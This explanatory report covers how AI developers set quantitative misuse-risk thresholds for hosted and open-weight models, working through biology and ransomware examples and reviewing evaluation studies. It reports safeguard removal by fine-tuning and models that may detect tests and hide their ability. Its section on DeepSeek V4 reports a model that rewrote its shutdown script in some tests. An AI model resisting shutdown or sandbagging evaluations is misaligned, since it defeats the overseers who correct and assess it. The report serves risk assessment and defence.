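The researchers estimated every quantity first for attackers without useful AI and then for attackers with AI of a given ability. The difference is the risk the AI adds. The AI may bring in new attackers, let each one attack more often, make attacks more likely to succeed, or increase the damage, for instance by raising the ransom a gang can collect. None of these four effects was the main cause of the increase across all nine scenarios. A developer that tests only whether its model makes an attack more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the added risk.

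The chance of success is usually the most complicated of the four. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits an attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. It estimates the chance of each step assuming the previous one worked, then multiplies the results. Three steps with a 50% chance each give the attack a 12.5% chance of success. If an attacker can try two independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is 44% for routes with chances of 30% and 20%.

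Narrow steps are easier to match with tests, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But modellers then have to name particular routes, and real attackers may find others. An expert asked a broad question, such as whether a state could get into a given network, can allow for routes that nobody has listed.

### A threshold for biological attacks

The imaginary developer can use a simpler risk model for biology because its limit already sets the harm at 1,000 or more deaths. It estimates that people worldwide will attempt such an attack 20 times a year and will try to use its model each time. For now, the developer has only this model and hosts it itself. Its safeguards stop 95% of the attempts from getting useful help. A blocked attacker may continue without the model, but then the model adds nothing to the risk.

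On average, then, one attempt a year gets help (20 × 0.05). If u is the uplift, meaning the rise in an attempt's chance of success because of the model, the model adds 20 × 0.05 × u expected catastrophes a year. Biology's share is 0.0004, so the uplift must stay below 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000 (20 × 0.05 × 0.0004 = 0.0004). The maximum uplift equals the share only because exactly one attempt a year gets past the safeguards. Better or worse safeguards would change it:

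| Attempts that safeguards stop (KCI) | Attempts helped per year | Highest uplift allowed per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 20 in 10,000 |

This calculation gives an expected number of events, while the limit is a probability. For numbers this small, the two are nearly equal. If the expected number is 0.0004, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−0.0004), or 0.00039992. The difference would matter for common events. For example, an expected number of 0.5 means a 39% chance of at least one.

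The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If the model encouraged people who would otherwise never have tried, the developer would have to count the whole chance that their attempts succeed.

No experiment could detect a rise of 4 in 10,000 in the success rate of real attacks, so the developer has to find a stage that it can test. Suppose that someone who completes the laboratory work has a 1 in 100 chance of going on to kill 1,000 people, and that the model helps only with the laboratory work. The limit then allows the model to raise the chance of completing that work by up to 4 percentage points (0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004). Researchers can measure this increase in an uplift study, in which volunteers attempt a harmless version of the work with or without the model. The testable threshold is therefore an increase of at most 4 percentage points in the study,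 provided that safeguards meet their own threshold of stopping at least 95% of attempts.

### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues took their figures for attacks without AI from incident reports, case studies and other records, and had a specialist review each risk model. To test these reviews, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with many past incidents.

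Records could not show how much a future AI would help with ransomware attacks on small companies, so nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates. They were asked how likely a given step of an attack would be to succeed if a particular benchmark task were the hardest an AI could reliably solve. There were ten quantities to estimate for each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each expert had 50 cases. For each case, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The group then discussed its answers, and everyone estimated again.

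A computer simulation combined the experts' answers by picking one expert at a time, drawing a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. Thousands of these draws produced a spread of possible yearly losses for each test score. A developer can use the results to find the score at which losses reach the developer's limit.

This takes experts weeks or months for a single scenario, so Murray and colleagues also used an AI model to simulate five different specialists, and relied on its answers for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the estimates were multiplied together, the human and simulated figures for how much AI increased the total risk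 differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

The human answers had problems too. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. For now, their models are more useful for showing where experts disagree.

### Using Bayesian networks to set thresholds

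Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which can combine expert opinion with test results and revise the estimates as evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues used a simplified version. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has several possible states, with a probability for each, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. For example, one arrow might run from the quality of AI-written attack code to the chance of breaking into a company, and another from that chance to yearly losses.

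To build a network, analysts break a threshold down into variables, draw the arrows between them and fill in the probabilities from tests, incident records and expert opinion. Where records are scarce, they can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, so that it counts for less as real evidence builds up. Suppose an expert estimates a success rate of 50% and the analysts give this the weight of 10 cases. If 90 real cases later include 18 successes, the combined estimate is (5 + 18) ÷ 100, or 23%.

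Analysts use Bayes' rule to update the network with test results. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model can write attack code as well as an expert. Models with this ability pass a test 90% of the time, and models without it pass 30% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, whereas a rule that treated the pass as proof would put it at 100%. The network then recalculates every variable that depends on this one, including the yearly losses.

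Analysts find a threshold by changing one variable at a time and noting the value at which the total risk reaches the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest using the same method to set intermediate limits that warn a developer before it reaches the final one. Analysts can also start from a catastrophe and work backwards to its most likely causes, or compare how much different defences would reduce the risk.

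Bayesian networks have practical limits. A variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and few of those will have any supporting data. The arrows can't form a loop, so it's hard to represent defenders and attackers who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues add that both the network's structure and its numbers need regular revision, and that the inputs may be biased. For example, security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address.

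### Uncertainty and the safety margin

A developer that has measured its model's uplift must still decide how to compare the uncertain estimate with a fixed threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) give developers the option of requiring either the mean estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) to be below the threshold.

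Suppose the imaginary developer recruits 200 volunteers and gives half of them the model. Five of the 100 without the model complete the laboratory work, compared with seven of the 100 with it. The estimated uplift is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 9 points, so the model passes if the developer uses the mean but fails if the developer uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues say that more work with a larger sample is needed when the interval overlaps the threshold. With 2,000 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, and the model would pass either way. But putting 4,000 people through laboratory work would be extremely expensive.

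For a developer that intends to publish weights, the upper end of the 95% interval is a better choice than the mean. A model whose true uplift is exactly at the threshold has about a 50% chance of passing if judged by the mean, but only about a 2.5% chance if judged by the upper end. Using the mean also removes a reason to run a large study, since the model is about as likely to pass a small one.

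Comparing the mean of a whole risk model with the limit is a stricter test than it sounds. In the human estimates for ransomware, a few very high values pulled the mean total risk above the middle half of the simulated results. A developer that compared the single most likely value with the limit would have seriously understated the expected harm. Murray and colleagues think their method probably still underestimates the total risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of it, and they would model those losses separately.

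A confidence interval from an uplift study covers only the error from having a limited number of volunteers, not uncertainty about the 20 attempts, the 95% or the 1 in 100. The developer needs a safety margin for that uncertainty, which it can size by repeating the calculation with pessimistic but plausible values. If people made 40 attempts a year and safeguards stopped only 90% of them, four attempts a year would get help instead of one. An uplift of 4 in 10,000 would then add 16 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, which is more than the developer's overall limit.

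The uplift would have to be below 1 in 10,000, or 1 percentage point in the study, to stay within biology's share even then. An estimate between 1 and 4 in 10,000 falls inside the margin, and the developer needs a rule for such cases before it decides whether to release the weights.

Assuming the worst about every quantity soon becomes too strict, because many estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A simulation that varies all the quantities together can reduce this problem. The developer could then require, say, 95% of the simulated results to fall below biology's share of the overall limit.

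For models that a developer intends to publish, Raman and colleagues suggest a much simpler margin, such as setting the capability threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. This needs no risk model, but a model with half of an expert's test score doesn't necessarily pose half of the risk. It might add almost no risk if every step of an attack requires expertise, or nearly as much as an expert-level model would if attackers lack only one moderately difficult skill.

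### Where test scores stop being reliable

Every threshold of this kind assumes that a score remains a good sign of danger. One common problem is saturation, when models solve nearly all of a test and it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's exercises in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% later that year. Even before Mythos Preview, models had therefore reached or nearly reached the 60% threshold in Campos and colleagues' fictional rule by the end of the year it was published.

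A developer can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but experts must then re-estimate what each score means. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are weakest for the most capable models, which matter most for release decisions.

Scores also correspond poorly to harm. The best model in Murray and colleagues' comparison solved 55% of Cybench, while the best on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws, scored 12.5%. Both tests measure hacking ability, but a 60% threshold would be just above the best score on one and far above it on the other. Neither measures how well a model persuades someone to open a fraudulent email. Murray and colleagues used them even for attacks that depend on such persuasion, because they had no suitable benchmark.

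A Cybench score below the fictional threshold would not have ruled out serious misuse. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and hold it to ransom. By November of that year, investigators had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Leading models were still failing at least 40% of Cybench's exercises at the time.

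A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Experts at a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raised this concern, along with saturation and the possibility that developers might game the tests. If a model holds back some of its ability when it detects a test, its score will be too low, and a larger sample won't help because every result is wrong in the same direction. Campos and colleagues ask evaluators to aim for an upper bound on ability and to try as hard as attackers would to draw that ability out. This should help, but evaluators can't easily tell how much ability remains hidden.

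Better tests would still leave gaps in the risk models. A risk model includes only the scenarios somebody has thought of, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk, but a developer checking a threshold needs an upper bound. If the imaginary developer believed that its scenarios covered only half of the biological risk, it would have to keep their combined risk within half of biology's share, or 2 in 10,000.

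Many risk models also treat uncertain quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is often good at the others. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success, both will succeed 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if the same skill determines both outcomes. Modelling these dependencies quickly becomes laborious, because ten quantities form 45 pairs.

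Cyber models are somewhat easier to check against experience than models of catastrophic biological attacks. If a cyber model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly damage barely changes, modelers know to look for a mistake. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Even if the models' estimates of total damage differ, the same safeguard may reduce damage most in all of them. That helps a developer choose safeguards, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is below the limit.

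Many companies have adopted the if-then rules without the limit that should determine them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes this approach in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A company first checks whether a model has a dangerous capability and then judges whether its safeguards make deployment acceptable. The Forum acknowledges that estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative than those in established industries.

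Jackson and colleagues reviewed companies' cyber thresholds and found yes-or-no cut-offs, undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and few explicit probabilities. Some thresholds did include numbers. For example, the AI company Magic set one at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. But a tenfold fall could lead to a few more attacks or to thousands, depending on how many attackers had been deterred by the cost.

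A company that has set its thresholds this way can still calculate the risk they permit by running the procedure in reverse. Suppose the imaginary developer had simply decided that an uplift of 10 percentage points in the laboratory study seemed acceptable. With the same 20 attempts and the same safeguards, that threshold would permit a yearly risk of 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, so biology alone would use up the whole risk budget.

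## Why open weights need lower thresholds

The hypothetical developer could allow an uplift of 4 in 10,000 per attempt only because its safeguards stopped 95% of attempts. Publishing the weights removes almost all of that protection, so the developer must keep the risk down by limiting what the model can do.

Suppose the developer publishes this model and nothing stops an attacker from using it. With the same invented numbers, all 20 attempts a year now get help instead of one, while biology's share of the risk budget stays at 4 in 10,000. The uplift must therefore stay below 0.0004 ÷ 20, or 2 in 100,000, which is one-twentieth of the threshold for the hosted model. Publishing a model exactly at the hosted threshold would add 20 × 0.0004, or 8 in 1,000, to the yearly risk, which is eight times the overall limit. Giving biology the whole risk budget would raise the threshold only to 5 in 100,000.

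The new threshold is also far harder to test. In the laboratory study, it allows an increase of at most 0.2 percentage points, compared with 4 for the hosted model. If the model gave no help, and 5% of volunteers completed the work with or without it, each group would need about 91,000 volunteers for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to typically fall to 0.2 points. Nobody will run a study that large, so the developer needs other evidence, such as tests in which even a modified version of the model fails at a step that attackers can't skip.

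That evidence gets harder to produce as models improve. Zhang notes that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model and can add safeguards when a test is inconclusive. A developer that plans to publish the weights would have to withhold them or accept the uncertainty.

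### The four dimensions of risk

Tse and colleagues also argue for lower thresholds in their framework, though without numbers. They assess a release on four dimensions, which they call deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience. These correspond roughly to the four terms of the imaginary developer's calculation:

yearly risk = attempts × share that safeguards miss × uplift in the laboratory × chance that laboratory success leads to 1,000 deaths

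For a published model exactly at the threshold, this is 20 × 1 × 0.002 × 0.01, or 4 in 10,000.

The share of attempts that safeguards miss depends largely on the deployment environment, which is the setting in which people run the model, including any oversight. A host can enforce the same rules for every user, but a downloaded model may run in a hospital, a bank or a home under whatever rules its user chooses.

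The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It includes attackers, accidents and faults in the model, so it covers more than the number of attempts. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Publishing the weights gives the model to all of these groups at once. A professional team can then remove the model's safeguards and share the altered copy with people who could not have removed them themselves.

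Enabling capabilities are the abilities that make a harmful scenario possible, especially those it could not happen without. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. Better screening of DNA orders or faster detection of outbreaks would reduce the chance that someone who succeeds in the laboratory goes on to kill 1,000 people. If that chance fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the laboratory threshold could double to 0.4 percentage points.

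From these dimensions Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model crosses a given threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. Nobody supervises the published model, so the same capability does more harm. People can also train it further, so its measured capability may understate what they can get out of it. The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, and has developers judge the four dimensions together. This avoids false precision, but a developer can call almost any reduction sufficient.

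Tse and colleagues allow the threshold to rise again as defences improve. Open weights can themselves help defenders improve them, but the net risk falls only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and attackers obtain them. A developer should raise its threshold only once the defences are in place, and it should consider defences in other countries too, because weights also reach places with little DNA screening and few laboratories able to identify a new outbreak.

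### Testing what an attacker could make from the weights

Testing only the released version of a model can miss much of the danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of a biological attack because it refused to answer them. OpenAI's researchers trained a private copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that copy beat the expert score of about 20%. An outsider with enough skill and money could have made a similar copy from the released weights.

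Evaluators should therefore test the most capable version that a skilled actor could make from the weights. Tse and colleagues call this the "upper envelope", and their green zone, which permits full release, requires acceptable risk even from maliciously modified versions. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, tests of the released version become more misleading as models grow.

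The gpt-oss experiment is the best-documented attempt to find this upper envelope. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the finished model (trained it further) to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before deciding whether to release it. The team assumed an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its own training tools in place of the adversary's and kept the modified versions private.

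In biology, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" capability threshold, which a model crosses in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

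Fine-tuning made much less difference in cybersecurity. The model improved slightly on professional hacking exercises, but the gain could have been due to chance, and every version scored below o3. On simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It failed mostly because of weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach.

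Wallace and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned model was on average less capable than o3 and that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available from open weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and decided that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field, and OpenAI then published the weights.

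This conclusion was reasonable for one model in 2025, but it doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026. Developers have since made the most progress on the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. GLM-5.2's results on AISI's simulated networks are one sign of this. Fine-tuning such a model for hacking could matter more than it did for gpt-oss, because the model can already carry out long tasks.

Even OpenAI's worst-case estimate did not reflect the worst possible case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only simple tools. They also didn't try restoring the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Each of these choices could make the estimate too low.

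A worst-case result also means little unless the testers specify the adversary they assumed. Zhang finds that developers often leave the adversary vague, and proposes describing it by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI was fairly clear about skill, infrastructure and money, but set no limit on how long its adversary would keep working. Time matters a great deal for published weights, because people can apply new techniques to a model years after its release. Suppose testers estimate the uplift of the imaginary developer's modified model at 1 in 100,000. The model is below the threshold at release, but would reach it if better techniques doubled the uplift.

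Other developers have been slow to follow OpenAI. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies no other frontier open-weight model with published results from pre-release adversarial fine-tuning. It also notes that research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although several other kinds of modification can weaken a model's safety. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

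### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Some safeguards are part of the model itself, so the imaginary developer was slightly too pessimistic in assuming that nothing would stop an attacker who had the weights. The most promising of these safeguards is removing dangerous material from the training data, because a user can't recover knowledge that the model never acquired.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several small models, of 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch. A keyword list flagged documents that might concern dangerous biology. In one version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered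 one on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models contained much less knowledge about topics related to biological threats, even after an attack that trained them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training had survived. Harmless further training, such as an ordinary business might do, quickly undid one leading safeguard of that type but had no effect on the filtered models.

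This is good evidence that filtering lasts longer than the alternatives, but weaker evidence that it would keep a frontier model safe. The models were tiny by current standards, and the questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. The longest attacks on the models took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a determined group could afford many times that much computing time. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when a user supplied it, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training. They note that someone who can find the information may not need the model much, but this is less reassuring if the information is harder to understand than to find.

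Filtering had little visible effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Halving the material on a topic is much weaker than removing it, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and that it works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

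A developer that filters its training data should count the benefit only once. Filtering lowers the model's uplift, so the benefit already appears when evaluators test the most capable version they can make from the weights. Counting it again as a safeguard that stops a share of attempts would make the model look safer than it is.

Training a finished model to resist tampering has a weaker record. Researchers who design these methods often report that their safeguards survive further training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same methods, the best survive only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so these techniques can at most make removing them burdensome.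 A developer should therefore give little weight to its own durability tests until an outside team has tried to break the safeguard.

Safeguards and hardware requirements still stop some people from misusing open weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will probably lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. If built-in safeguards stopped half of the 20 attempts, the imaginary developer could double its threshold to 4 in 100,000. But the safeguards would stop fewer attempts once somebody shared a copy without them or offered to run one for others.

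### What a provider's safeguards add

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of a Chinese open-weight model with and without extra guardrails, which give some idea of how much protection a provider can add. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but it agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings.

The guardrails improved the model's resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, and helped most in biology. In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The shutdown result should be treated with caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Concordia AI also found that DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight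 models in all five areas examined, but warned that this doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk from deployment.

The same gain in points can imply different thresholds, depending on the starting score. Suppose the score were the percentage of attacks that the model resists. A gain of 47.3 points from a starting score of 50 would cut successful attacks from 50% to 2.7%, so the threshold without guardrails would have to be almost nineteen times lower. From a starting score of 20, the same gain would cut them from 80% to 32.7%, and the threshold would have to be only about two and a half times lower.

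Concordia AI's comparison probably understates how much protection is lost when weights are published. The evaluators accessed the model through an online interface and didn't retrain it, so their results without guardrails only cover attackers who don't modify the weights.

### How exposed hosted models are

Defenders of open weights can reply that hosted models are vulnerable too. Concordia AI's attacks, which adapted to the model's defences, cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points. Researchers have also used fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes from this that restricting publication does not solve the more basic problem of harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues also accept that open and closed models differ less clearly in practice than in principle.

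The reply has real force, because the twentyfold difference in the example comes entirely from the assumption that hosted safeguards stop 95% of attempts. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the difference depends on how many attempts they really stop:

| Attempts that hosted safeguards really stop | Highest uplift allowed if hosted | Highest uplift allowed if published | Published threshold is lower by |
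|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 95% | 40 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 20 times |
| 75% | 8 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 4 times |
| 50% | 4 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 times |

But weak hosted safeguards lower only the threshold for hosting, and the threshold for publishing the weights stays at 2 in 100,000 in every row. A developer that discovers its safeguards are poor should restrict its hosted model, but it has no new reason to think publishing the weights is safe.

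Unlike a publisher, a host can also stop offering fine-tuning, screen the data that customers submit, or limit the service to customers it has vetted. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that removing a model's protections by fine-tuning is far cheaper when its weights are public. Publication can also weaken other companies' safeguards, since attackers may study an open-weight model privately to find flaws in similar closed ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

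Thieves could also steal a hosted model's weights, and the developer would then have no more control over them than if it had published them. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the imaginary developer's weights at the start of a year and posts them online, the expected number of attempts that get help that year rises from 1 to 1.95 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20). The highest uplift allowed for the hosted model then falls from 4 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, which is still ten times the threshold for publication. The gap between the two thresholds would be larger if the thief were a government that kept the weights to itself, since most of the 20 attackers would never get them.

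## Comparing with models already available and adding up the risk

The imaginary developer has so far compared people who have its model with people who have no AI model at all. But anyone can already download capable models, and an attacker who can't get this one may use another. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. To measure it, a developer has to choose a baseline, which describes what attackers could use if the developer withheld the model.

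*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

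Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk. Earlier studies disagreed partly because each had covered different steps. Evidence is still limited, and Casper and colleagues call it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### How the baseline changes the answer

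Suppose 6% of people who have the imaginary developer's new model complete the laboratory work. As before, people make 20 attempts a year, and someone who completes the work has a 1 in 100 chance of going on to kill 1,000 people. The developer plans to publish the weights, and biology's share of its risk budget is 4 in 10,000 a year. Suppose also, for the table, that the developer knows the success rates exactly. All the numbers are invented.

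| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Increase from the new model | Added yearly risk | Within biology's share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 5.0% | 1.0 points | 20 in 10,000 | No |
| Best existing open-weight model | 5.9% | 0.1 points | 2 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Leading hosted model, safeguards working | 5.1% | 0.9 points | 18 in 10,000 | No |
| Leading hosted model, safeguards bypassed | 8.0% | none | none | Yes |
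| Human expert | 40% | none | none | Yes |

The same model either uses five times biology's share or adds no risk, depending on the baseline. A developer that reports "no significant marginal risk" without naming its baseline therefore tells the public very little. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

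The two rows for hosted models differ only in whether attackers can get past the safeguards. If most attackers can't, a hosted model's full ability is the wrong baseline, because those attackers can't use it. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with both closed and open-weight models, so readers can at least see both results.

Human experts are a poor baseline for measuring the risk from novices. In this example, novices with the new model do far worse than experts, but they still do better than they would alone, and few of them could persuade a virologist to help. Expert scores are more useful for judging whether a model could replace a scarce specialist. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that evaluators need to measure and report human performance more carefully for such comparisons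 to be informative.

Some risks have no baseline to subtract. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk of an attack without language models and then the increase from adding them. They note that this works differently for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

### What withholding a model would prevent

The best argument for a post-AI baseline is that withholding abilities people already have prevents little harm. In the example, keeping the new model private would avoid an added risk of only 2 in 10,000 a year if every attacker would otherwise use the best existing open-weight model. Tse and colleagues also regard the added risk as minimal when an open model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends considering marginal risk so that restrictions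 stay proportionate to the danger.

Such comparisons are also easier to make than estimates of total risk. A laboratory study can show that one model helps volunteers more than another, even if nobody knows how many terrorists there are. If the baseline is a rival's open-weight model, the developer can download it and run the same tests on it.

However, a developer that uses this argument has to apply the same comparison to the benefits. If a similar model is already available, hospitals and researchers can use it too, so a new release that adds little danger because it adds little ability may also add little benefit.

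The argument also assumes that attackers know about the existing model and can easily switch to it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, question both assumptions. They mainly discuss companies that weaken safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but the same assumptions matter when a company publishes weights. An attacker may never have heard of the most dangerous model, or may find it too hard to run.

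These conditions can easily change the decision. Suppose that only half of the 20 attempts would use the existing open-weight model, because the other attackers don't know about it, but all 20 would use the new model because it is better known. The new model adds 0.1 points for the first 10 attempts and a full point for the other 10. The added risk is then 11 in 10,000 a year, well over biology's share, even though the new model is barely more capable than the old one.

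Attackers may also combine models that are good at different steps. Accidents are another problem for the argument, because harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who receive it, even if another company's model gives equally bad advice. A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, to show that better reasoning can make misuse more practical if safeguards fail, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards.

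Comparing new systems with existing ones is an established practice in other fields. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But they find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

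Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July 2026. It explained its reasoning two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing it would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models.

Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three parts of Thinking Machines' own tests. The first part tested Inkling's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks in which the model operates software tools. The third mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that resembled them, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

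Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

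Finally, Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst that an attacker could get from the weights. From all these results, it concluded that publishing the weights would probably not add materially to the risk from open-weight models already available.

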